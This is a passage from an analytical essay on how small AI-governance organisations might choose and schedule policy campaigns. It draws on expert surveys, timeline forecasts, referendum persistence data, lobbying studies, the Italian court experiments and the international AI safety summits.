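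This is a strong objection to choosing the goal with the highest average rating. It is weaker against surveys that also let respondents suggest new ideas, as this one did. When the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran a survey the following spring, respondents added 50 practices to the 50 on its list. Only two of the additions came from more than one person, and the results did not show which were good.

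*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found far more agreement than Muehlhauser had. The survey asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at such companies. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each proposed practice and 4.6% disagreed. Muehlhauser was among the respondents, so the two findings come from overlapping groups of people.

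The GovAI survey did not ask respondents to choose between practices or consider what each would cost, so they could support every one. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording also raised agreement. For example, respondents backed a pause in development if a model showed "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but did not have to say what would count as sufficient. The survey also left open why, how and when companies should adopt each practice. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

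On a scale from −2 to 2, experts gave outside audits of models 1.8 and reporting of safety incidents 1.7. The five-person organisation is considering a campaign for each, and it has no reason to prefer one based on these scores. The lowest scores are slightly more informative. Experts gave only 0.4 to notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model, and 0.6 to avoiding releases much more capable than any existing model. These scores show less support for both ideas, but they don't show whether the doubters thought them harmful or just unrealistic.

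### Whether agreement has grown

Some later exercises did rank the options. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and had 14 workshop participants score possible areas of work. It combined these inputs into an estimate of cost-effectiveness and selected areas that did well on both importance and cost-effectiveness. This suggests that experts can rank options when the field is narrow and they are required to. The ranking still depends on their judgement of how much each area matters.

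The February 2026 survey covered a wider field, with 59 respondents who were leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk. Forty-three wanted more effort on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Asked to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. In papers written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight, but disagreed about how well efforts to align AI were going and whether AI systems could be trusted to do alignment work themselves.

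One critic said the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk, and the organisers had promoted memos urging more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them. Both accounts are compatible with a real shift of opinion within one part of the field.

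The order of priorities is different elsewhere. Ojanen and colleagues found that their European panel ranked transparent, fair and trustworthy AI across all sectors first, followed by safety evaluations of advanced models, regulation of computing power and antitrust policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad agreement, but on priorities for scientific research. It adds that technical solutions would be far from sufficient without robust policies.

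Agreement has probably grown on particular safety measures and, among people worried about extreme risks, on the need for political work. There is little sign that it has grown on the basic strategic questions Muehlhauser listed. None of these later exercises repeated the 2022 survey's questions with the same people, so the size of any change is unknown.

### Research, drafting or advocacy

In 2025 Green-Lowe argued that the field already had enough good ideas but too few people promoting them. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, an overview of the series in which Green-Lowe made this case, estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate. Elsewhere in the series, Green-Lowe gives the ratio as "at least 3". Green-Lowe reasons that AI developers have private incentives to take risks with everyone's safety, and that people understand this problem fairly well, but overturning the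 incentives takes political effort. On this view, advocacy is the field's central activity and should therefore have most of its staff.

Good proposals also need people to bring them to decision makers. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* cites Green-Lowe's estimate that the average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, estimates that the US has about 3.6 researchers per advocate and reports that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. *Best practices already exist*, part of the same argument, points to cheap measures that companies and governments have still not taken, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

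Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" proposals that, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody was adequately developing and promoting. A reader who supported the project gave quick verdicts on ten of them:

| Proposal | What was missing in 2025 | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pledge to share windfall profits from AI | Text for a company charter | Good, but not critical |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks between developers | A sample waiver letter | Good |
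| Strict liability for harm from AI | Bills for each US state | None given |
| Easier visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | Unclear: espionage |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Amounts and a sample policy | Unclear: may encourage risk-taking |
| Public grants for safety research | A specific funding request | Hard to spend well |
| International hotline for AI crises | A detailed plan | Good |
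| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Costs, inspectors and penalties | Good |
| Ban or boycott of autonomous weapons | Treaty text | Unclear: may be unstable |
| Company compliance with NIST's framework | Pledges and scorecards | May give false security |
| Access to models for outside researchers | Minimum terms | Voluntary, or not worth the political cost |

The reader judged only three of the eleven proposals, plus the windfall pledge, to be robustly good. These were snap judgements by someone who was not a policy professional. But if they are even roughly right, an advocate who picks a proposal because nobody else is promoting it could easily spend a year on something useless or harmful. The reader thought that a field should generate many more ideas than it drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some promising ones turn out badly. Green-Lowe agreed about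 the number of ideas but disagreed about the time needed, arguing that proposing an idea should be quick and that drafting it is the hard part.

The ratio of researchers to advocates does not by itself show that an extra advocate would do more good than an extra researcher. With logarithmic returns, the extra advocate would do three times as much good if research and advocacy were equally important and tractable, but nobody has shown that they are. One good analysis can serve advocates in 50 states, while a second advocate may only compete with the first for the same half hour of a staffer's time. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, and openly described the first post in the series as partly a fundraiser.

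*Position* argues the opposite, calling for targeted technical research to make current regulatory proposals work. Green-Lowe's own list supports part of this. The Center for AI Policy never worked out how much insurance developers should have to carry, and Green-Lowe knew of no concrete estimates of the cost of building monitoring features into AI chips. Both gaps need research, though more practical research than most of what Green-Lowe criticises.

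Whether research is worth the delay depends on how uncertain the staff are and how reliable the research is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm. Its expected value is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 8) = 2.8. The organisation could instead spend half its year finding out whether the campaign would help or harm, and campaign only if it would help. Half a campaign does half as much good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, which is slightly better. If the research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the value drops to about 2.1, and the staff should campaign straight away. If they were already 90% sure that the campaign would help, even perfect research would reduce the expected value by almost half.

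Research is most useful where informed people disagree about whether a goal helps or harms and a study could realistically settle the disagreement. According to Muehlhauser, studies of the big strategic questions rarely settled them. Drafting a bill can answer smaller questions with less effort, since even a three-page bill requires its drafters to decide who will enforce it and how enforcement will be funded.

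### How forecasts change the choice

Some goals take years to achieve, so the choice also depends on how soon very capable AI will arrive, and forecasts still differ widely. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Legg and Erdil were forecasting different events, so they disagree less than the dates suggest, but they would still plan differently.

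Suppose that stricter testing at a few companies takes a year to achieve and would reduce risk by 1 unit, while an international inspection body takes five years and would reduce it by 3. Suppose also that either counts only if it is in place when very capable AI arrives. If work starts in December 2026, testing would be ready at the end of 2027 and the inspection body at the end of 2031. The inspection body is the better choice if the chance that very capable AI arrives after 2031 is more than a third of the chance that it arrives after 2027. Erdil's median of 2040 easily meets this condition. Legg's forecast gives only a 35% chance of arrival after 2027, so testing would be worth about 0.35 units, and the inspection body would be worth more if at least 12 of those 35 percentage points fell after 2031. But on that forecast, very capable AI would probably arrive before either goal was in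 place, so someone who accepts it should look first for changes that take months.

The leaders surveyed in February were in between, with a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AGI, defined as systems able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The survey did not establish why. People with longer timelines may think technical researchers will have time to solve the problem, or worry more about what governments and companies do with AI that works as intended.

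Shorter timelines also weaken the case for Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility over many years. Someone who takes a junior government post in 2027 may be influential by 2037, which is useful if Erdil's timeline is right but probably too late if Legg's is. Organisations can instead work through people who already have access, though there are few of them.

Wentworth thinks people in this field give timelines at least ten times as much attention as their strategic relevance warrants. That criticism is fair when the same goal is best for every plausible arrival date of advanced AI. An incident-reporting law that could pass within a year would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2040, so its supporters don't need to agree on a forecast first. For slower goals, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies against several possible futures, because neither experts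 nor forecasters predict AI reliably. Staff could write down an early and a late arrival date, estimate what each goal would achieve in both cases, and drop any goal that fails badly in either, though this would sometimes mean giving up the goal that is best in the most likely future.

### How long adopted policies last

The value of winning a law also depends on how long it stays in force and whether someone else would have passed it soon anyway. Analysts who estimate the benefits of campaigns have often assumed that success adds about five years of the policy. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this kind of assumption using more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums since 1900 (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

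Freitas-Groff compared proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and a later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote. According to Freitas-Groff's own summary, *How long do policy changes matter*, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed within the first few years or decades, and after that the gap narrowed more slowly.

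The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies built up their own support. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote, or more news coverage before it, were less likely to last. This suggests that a campaign on a neglected issue may have longer-lasting effects than one on a well-known issue.

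For the incident-reporting law, the result weakens the argument that a campaign would only get the law passed two years sooner. A narrow defeat may prevent the law from passing for decades. But AI rules differ from most of these policies. A rule that relies on a technical threshold can become obsolete while still in force, and legislators who can negotiate over details often pass a weaker version of a failed proposal later. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation, with hints that policies persist less when they are easy to adjust up or down.

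Freitas-Groff also notes that transformative AI might change everything, in which case only the years before it arrives count. If such AI is ten years away, a gap of at least 40 percentage points still means at least four extra years of the policy on average, which is close to the old assumption. Persistence also makes mistakes more harmful, because a narrowly adopted bad law is as likely to last as a good one. This strengthens the case for checking whether a proposal could backfire before anyone promotes it.

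### Comparing policies by simulation

Practitioners can't hold a referendum on each proposal to see which works. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried using AI to compare proposals instead. They looked at three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each, such as "news publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories". The 31 measures against political manipulation can form more than two billion different packages.

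Barnett and colleagues gave each package a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ express how much the user cares about each part. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm, set about five years in the future, as if the package were in force. A model then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, before and after the rewrite. The researchers rated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3 and marked some measures as legally or technically impossible. The estimates of public support came from people who had rated how much they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was.

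Two billion packages were too many to score, so the team used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a random set of packages (201 for political manipulation) and scores them. It then combines the measures of two packages at a time, favoring those with higher scores, and occasionally adds or removes a measure at random. It keeps the three best packages and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. The method finds good packages but may miss the best one.

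The weights changed the answer a great deal:

| What the user cares about | Average number of measures | Fall in severity (on a 5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm reduction at half the weight, the rest split | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm reduction and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Packages of three measures reduced severity by about 95% as much as packages of eleven. If this held in the real world, an organisation that can afford three campaigns could achieve nearly as much as one that can afford eleven. But the result may be partly an effect of the method. A language model that rewrites a story under a new policy will probably write one in which the policy works, and a few measures may be enough to make the story's outcome less severe.

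The formula also favours small packages. It adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public support, so adding a second, equally popular measure raises the total cost without raising the average support. A different but equally reasonable formula might favour larger packages.

Barnett and colleagues say they measured perceived harm, not actual harm. Their model's ratings matched average human ratings fairly well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.79, but individual people disagreed widely about the same stories. The four authors rated difficulty themselves, on a single scale that combined legal, political and technical obstacles, and they agreed only moderately with one another. The public ratings came from online participants who did not represent any electorate, and no policymaker tested the method.

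The simulation showed why someone has to check feasibility separately. When the team left cost out of the formula, two thirds of the runs recommended at least one measure that the team considered impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Each run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. At that price, a small organisation could use the method to find combinations its staff had overlooked, but it would still have to find out who could adopt them and whether they would work.

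## How dividing effort changes what gets finished

Suppose the five-person organisation has assessed its five possible campaigns and expects each to do the same amount of good. It still has to decide how many to run at once. Starting all five pleases more funders and allies, but it delays the first results and may leave every campaign with too little staff time to succeed.

### One at a time or all at once

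Each campaign needs 200 days of work, and the organisation has 1,000 days of staff time a year. If all five people work on one campaign at a time, they finish the campaigns after 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12 months. If they divide their time equally among the five campaigns, they finish all of them after 12 months. The average campaign therefore finishes after 7.2 months in sequence and 12 in parallel.

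A deadline makes the difference larger. If the legislature's session closes at the end of month 8, staff who worked in sequence have finished three campaigns, while staff who worked in parallel have finished none and have five that are each two thirds done.

Parallel work also takes longer if people lose time moving between subjects. If switching takes up a tenth of their time, they have 900 useful days a year instead of 1,000, and finish after 13.3 months. Giving each person one campaign would avoid most of the switching, but nothing would finish before month 12, and a campaign would stop whenever its one person fell ill or resigned.

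The example assumes that anyone can do any of the work. If only the former engineer can do the 60 technical days that each campaign needs, a campaign takes at least 3.6 months even when everyone works on it. A team working in sequence would then finish two campaigns by month 8 and all five by month 18. The other four people could use their spare time during each campaign to prepare the next, so some overlap makes sense even for a team that wants to finish campaigns in order.

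### How the best number depends on the chance of success

Two hundred days of work rarely guarantee that a campaign succeeds, but more work raises the chance. The best number of campaigns depends on how that chance, p, rises with the days spent, d. This number is very different under two hypothetical curves.

With early gains, p = 1 − exp(−d/400). The first 200 days give a 39% chance of success, and the next 200 add only 24 percentage points. With a threshold, p = d² ÷ (d² + 400²). The first 200 days give a 20% chance, and the next 200 add 30 points, because much of the early work pays off only once there is enough of it. Expected wins are the number of campaigns multiplied by the chance that each succeeds:

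| Campaigns | Days for each | Chance each, early gains | Expected wins, early gains | Chance each, threshold | Expected wins, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92% | 0.92 | 86% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 500 | 71% | 1.43 | 61% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 333 | 57% | 1.70 | 41% | 1.23 |
| 4 | 250 | 46% | 1.86 | 28% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 200 | 39% | 1.97 | 20% | 1.00 |

The organisation should run all five campaigns if gains come early, but only two or three if there is a threshold. With a threshold, expected wins per day of work, d ÷ (d² + 400²), are highest when a campaign gets 400 days, and 1,000 days are enough for two and a half such campaigns. An organisation with ten staff would have room for five. An estimate of how much work one campaign needs is therefore more useful than a rule such as "never run more than three campaigns".

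Time lost to switching between campaigns lowers the best number of campaigns to run. If each campaign after the first takes 50 days a year of extra coordination, two campaigns on the threshold curve yield 1.17 expected wins and three yield 1.08. With early gains, four and five campaigns tie at 1.65.

Some organisations also want to avoid winning nothing, perhaps because their main grant is up for renewal. If campaigns succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one win on the threshold curve is 86% with one campaign, 85% with two, 79% with three and 67% with five. For these organisations, two campaigns look better than three. With early gains, the chance is 92% however staff divide their time.

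Nobody has measured these curves for policy work. The threshold seems more realistic for passing a contested law, which needs a text, a sponsor and a majority. When an organisation is advising an agency that already wants to act, early gains seem more realistic, because a good ten-page memo may achieve most of what a year of work would. An organisation that does both kinds of work could reasonably run two large campaigns and answer several small requests.

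### The Italian judges

The best evidence on working on many things at once comes from Italian labour courts. The economists Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico call the practice "task juggling". *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2014) sets out a theoretical model of one worker who receives a steady stream of projects. If the worker keeps too many open, each takes longer and the rate of output falls. In the model, a sensible person would still end up in this position because clients and co-workers each lobby the worker to start their project before the others.

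Alternating between tasks can increase the average time it takes to finish them. Suppose a judge has two cases that each need two hearings. If the judge finishes one case before starting the other, they close after hearings two and four, an average of three. If the judge alternates between them, they close after hearings three and four, an average of 3.5.

The economists tested the idea with records from judges who all received the same workload. *The inefficiency of worker time use* (Ichino, Persico and Coviello, 2015) found that judges who juggled more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. A lottery assigned the cases, so some judges happened to receive harder ones and had to keep more open. The researchers used this chance variation to separate the effect of juggling from the possibility that slow judges accumulate open cases because they are slow. They estimated that a 1%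 increase in juggling made cases last about 2% longer. Juggling had no apparent effect on quality, measured by how often the parties appealed.

A field experiment in Rome's labour court of appeal showed that judges could work on fewer cases at once, although critics in the Italian judiciary had replied that they could not. The head of one section had heard the earlier results at a workshop, volunteered the section and persuaded five colleagues to join. *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) compared these six judges with 44 others in the same court, from more than five years before the change to nearly four years after it.

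Judges originally scheduled one hearing at a time. Each new hearing went to the end of the calendar, so a judge usually returned to a case after about nine months and more than 500 other cases. In January 2011, six judges began estimating how many hearings a new case would need and booking them all at the start, at least six weeks apart. This shortened their average case by 111 days, or 12%, relative to the other judges. The gaps between their working days grew slightly compared with those of their colleagues, so the improvement did not come from working more.

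The 12% is relative to an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, because the whole court was slowing down. The average wait for a hearing rose from 264 to 336 days among the other judges and from 333 to 356 among the six. The six started out slower, so they might have caught up somewhat anyway, though Bray and colleagues found no sign of that in the years before the change. With only six judges in the group, chance is a bigger concern. The researchers reassigned judges to the two groups at random 10,000 times, allowing for differences between judges and months, and 368 of the random groupings produced stronger effects on both speed and the share of hearings that closed a case. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the possibility isn't negligible.

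The judges also reported that they forgot fewer facts. Their rulings had an appeal rate 3.8 percentage points lower than the other judges' rulings, but the estimated difference falls to 1.5 points after full statistical adjustment. Since the earlier study found no effect on appeals, the evidence for better decisions is weaker than the evidence for faster ones.

### When to finish what you have started

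Bray and colleagues also worked out that finishing one case at a time is the best policy when work already done makes a case more likely to close at its next hearing. This was true in Rome, where 29% of first hearings, 37% of second hearings and 45% of third hearings closed a case. Judges have even more reason to follow this policy if they forget cases between hearings. If the chance of closing falls with each hearing, because the cases still open are mostly the hard ones, and judges forget nothing, they should rotate among cases.

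The same test applies to campaigns. On the threshold curve, the chance that the next day of work wins a campaign keeps rising until the campaign has had 400 days of work, so the staff should not drop it for a new one before then. On the early-gains curve, each further day on a campaign that has not yet been won has a 1 in 400 chance of winning it, however long the staff have already worked on it. If they know as soon as they win and move on immediately, they should expect about 2.4 wins a year whether they run campaigns one at a time or in parallel. The table gives at most 1.97 because it fixes the number of days for each campaign in advance, so some days go to campaigns that have already been won. The advantage of spreading effort on that curve therefore depends on not learning the results until the end, as when a legislature votes on everything in its last week.

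### How far the court results apply to policy work

The direction of the effect probably carries over to policy work better than its size. A Rome judge could hold 40 hearings a day and had hundreds of open cases, whereas a policy group may have five campaigns, and cutting those to two is a different change from rearranging a judge's calendar. Every court case also ends eventually, while a campaign can fail, so the judge studies measure speed and are little help in estimating the chance of winning. Campaigners also have to follow somebody else's timetable, whereas judges set their own hearing dates.

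Forgetting seems likely to matter at least as much in policy work. After nine months away from a bill, staff have to reread it, find out who has changed jobs and rebuild their contacts. The lobbying explanation also fits well, because a foundation, a coalition partner and a board member may each want to see progress on a favourite issue. Starting work on all three issues is the easiest way to satisfy them, but none of them sees how the resulting delay affects the other two.

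Research on other occupations suggests that the loss of a tenth in the earlier example is not extreme. Bray and colleagues cite an estimate from a study of hospital doctors that the hospital could treat 20% more patients if doctors lost no time moving between cases, which implies a loss of about a sixth of capacity. They also cite evidence that some variety helps. People with more than one project can work on one while another is quiet, and bankers were more productive when their work varied from day to day. The Rome judges kept about six weeks' worth of cases open because lawyers needed that long to prepare between hearings. A campaigner waiting two months for a committee's reply has the same reason to keep a second campaign going.

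### Insurance and learning

The five campaigns address different risks, and the organisation may be wrong about which matters most. Spreading its time limits the damage from a mistake. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines this argument without assuming diminishing returns. It shows that anyone who wants to do the most good on average should then put everything into the option with the highest expected value. Spreading is best for someone who wants to keep the largest possible loss small.

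Suppose a year of work on risk A would do between 0 and 10 units of good, and a year on risk B between 0 and 5. An organisation that works only on A could lose 5 units compared with the best choice, and one that works only on B could lose 10. If it spends two thirds of the year on A and one third on B, it loses at most 3.3. But this result depends entirely on the upper limits of 10 and 5, which are guesses.

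One commenter on the post questioned whether this kind of caution makes sense when the benefits go to other people. Suppose someone can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help just one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. Both people would prefer the first option, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%, but a sufficiently risk-averse helper would still choose the second. A policy group that spreads its work to avoid the embarrassment of backing the wrong issue may be making a similar mistake.

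Learning which campaigns are most promising is a better reason for a small organisation to spread its effort, at least briefly. The staff could spend 20 days on each of the five campaigns, then choose two and bring each of those up to 470 days. On the threshold curve, this lowers expected wins from 1.22 to about 1.16. The trial is worthwhile if it leads the staff to campaigns that are more than about 5% better than the ones they would otherwise have picked.

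### Being ready when a window opens

Nobody can reliably predict which issue will get a policy window, but this uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour running a campaign on every issue. Suppose a window will open for exactly one of the five campaigns, each equally likely, and that a campaign can succeed only if it has one. On the threshold curve, the chance of a win is then a fifth of the expected wins in the table, so the best number of campaigns stays the same. The chance is 17% with one campaign, about 25% with three and 20% with five.

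The ability to move staff changes the result much more. If the organisation spends 100 days on each campaign in the first half of the year, and the window opens for one of them at midyear, it can put its remaining 500 days into that campaign, which then has 600 days in total and a 69% chance of success. The plan works only if the early preparation keeps its value, the window stays open for months, and the organisation's funders let it move staff. An organisation whose grants commit each employee to a separate topic gets the delays of parallel work without this benefit.

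### Worldview diversification

The best-known argument for spreading resources comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) argues for putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs, about both facts and values, that favours one kind of giving. For example, someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's would have ranked campaigns for cage-free farms about 10,000 times ahead of the best malaria charity, while someone who gives hens no moral weight would think those campaigns did no good.

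One reason to divide money among worldviews is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting ten such sums into the best does 10 units of good, and spreading them does 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that diversification loses this advantage when one option is orders of magnitude better. Another reason to diversify is that some values may have no common scale, and a funder would then be unable to calculate which worldview is best.

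Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that guide the organization's work today: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Most campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI fall under global catastrophic risk, so a group choosing between audits and incident reporting is not choosing between these worldviews. A choice between working on catastrophic risks and working on unfair hiring comes closer. According to the page, smaller donors, or those with more conviction, may sensibly focus on a single area. Karnofsky thought diversification made no sense for an individual giving even $100,000 a year.

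Karnofsky also saw a large benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with one to three others who know it well enough to give informed feedback. Five people could cover two causes this way, or perhaps three if some of them helped on more than one, but they could not cover five causes.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) describes a further problem with dividing resources into fixed shares. Suppose an organisation always gives half its time to catastrophic risks and half to everyday harms. This year, 100 more days would do 4 units of good on catastrophic risks or 1 unit on everyday harms, and next year the figures are reversed. Moving 100 days from everyday harms to catastrophic risks this year, and 100 days the other way next year, would gain 3 units on each, so even someone who refuses to compare the two kinds of good should prefer it to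 the even split.

Open Philanthropy had planned to set aside separate "buckets" of money for different worldviews, and to consider whether to treat them as agents that could trade with one another. Sempere suggests letting worldviews trade resources, but regards this as a patch and would rather have funders estimate the relative value of different causes, while conceding that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. A small organisation can get much of the benefit of trading by fixing its shares over several years instead of each year, so that it can follow the legislative calendar.

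### What one organisation drops, another can cover

Spreading effort across several priorities protects against choosing the wrong one, but that protection is generally worth more to a field than to one organisation within it. If a policy group concentrates on audits and that turns out to be the wrong choice, the damage is limited as long as other groups work on something else. If every group divides its time in the same way, the field covers everything but may do none of it well enough.

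Suppose five organisations of five people each face the threshold curve. If all of them run the same five campaigns without coordinating, each campaign has five separate 20% chances, which give it a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and the field can expect about 3.4 wins. If each organisation runs only one of the five campaigns, and each picks a different one, the expected number rises to 4.3. If they divide 12 different campaigns among themselves, with three organisations running two each and two running three each, the field covers more than twice as many concerns and can expect about 6.1 wins.

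This division of labour doesn't happen by itself, because organisations can all choose the same popular issue, particularly when they depend on the same few funders. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, another forum post, cites the worry that when one funder with a single outlook controls most of the money, one error of method or philosophy can spread through the whole system. Five specialist groups selected by one foundation may protect against such errors much less than they appear to.

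*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how funders can help create organisations to fill the gaps, but funders' staff time is scarce too, so some gaps will remain. An organisation that wants to specialise should therefore find out who else works on the campaigns it plans to drop. If nobody does, it can pass its draft text and contacts to another group, or tell a funder about the gap.

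## What happened when AI governance efforts widened or narrowed

The Italian judges could close a case without winning anyone's vote, but campaigners depend on legislators and officials who may never act. The best evidence on how often campaigns succeed is a study of lobbying in Washington done long before today's AI.

### How often lobbying changes anything

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the US federal government. They drew organisations from lobbying registers, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. Earlier researchers had often started from well-publicised fights or from bills that were voted on, and most issues never reach a vote. The issues in the sample ranged from trade relations with China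 to payments for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years to see who got what they wanted.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* identified 2,221 advocates, about 40% of them government officials, and grouped them into 214 sides, each with a shared goal. Typically one side wanted a change and the other wanted to prevent it. Little happened on most issues. According to the book's published description, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. If that 5% is a share of statistical variance, the correlation between resources and success was below about 0.22. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy.

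*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how a campaign to abolish a 3% phone tax that dated from 1898 stalled despite wide support. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups backed abolition, nobody organised against them, and the House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and an attempt to pass the measure as part of a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for other reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut had gone.

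Money still matters in ways this research design can easily miss. Leech and colleagues found that resources were fairly evenly split between the two sides of an issue, because poorer citizen groups often allied with businesses. Existing law already reflects the past victories of wealthy groups, which now only have to defend it. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that money lets groups take part in the contest, and that the congressional agenda omits poor people's concerns. A sample of lobbied issues leaves out those nobody could afford to lobby on. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a small top tier of groups does seem to influence policy, even though total spending on the two sides cancels out.

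The study suggests that a group seeking a new AI law should plan for probably not getting one within four years, and give more weight to allies in government than to the size of its own budget.

### Narrow groups and broad ones

The 98-issue study was designed to explain who wins on an issue, so it offers little guidance on how many issues a group should take on. Research on where groups lobby is somewhat more useful. In an earlier study, Baumgartner and Leech examined 137 issues from lobbying reports filed in 1996. The busiest 5% of issues attracted more than 45% of the lobbying, and the quieter half attracted less than 3%. A group that specializes in one of the quieter issues faces little competition but has few allies to help get the issue onto a crowded agenda.

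One case in the later study shows how a specialist can beat a much richer generalist. American banks had tried for decades to stop credit unions (non-profit lenders owned by their members) from expanding. The banks had more money and had contacts in every congressional district, but they kept losing. Credit unions had a friendly small-town image and a federal regulator that existed mainly to keep their industry sound. The regulator probably mattered more than the credit unions' narrow focus. Most AI policy groups have neither the image nor such a regulator.

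A broad organisation can also run a narrow campaign. Friends of the Earth works on many environmental issues and had 120 to 150 staff when it began its Big Ask campaign in 2005. The campaign had one demand, a binding national climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. Practitioners debating focus should therefore distinguish how many subjects an organisation covers from how many things it asks legislators to do. The AI cases that follow differ in both.

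### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK called the first AI Safety Summit to get governments to recognise and manage the risks of the most capable models. Later hosts added subjects:

| Summit | Agenda | Signatories of the main declaration | Most specific results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU | UK and US safety institutes, an international scientific report |
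| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | A $400 million foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including jobs, access to computing power and safety | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing |

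As the agenda grew, more countries signed, but the promises on safety became harder to check. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish a particular kind of document by the Paris summit, so outsiders could see which ones missed the deadline. A government could probably satisfy much of the New Delhi declaration by continuing what it was already doing.

The resources governments committed are hard to add up. The UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its safety institute. For most other governments, the main commitment was probably the time of ministers and officials, and a day spent on seven themes leaves little time for each.

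The wider agenda is only one possible reason for the weaker safety commitments. The US had a new president by the time of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI. Even a summit devoted entirely to safety might have failed to win American support. As hosts, France also hoped to attract investment, and India wanted to include countries that had played little part in setting the first agenda. Many of those countries might not have attended another meeting about a handful of American and Chinese models.

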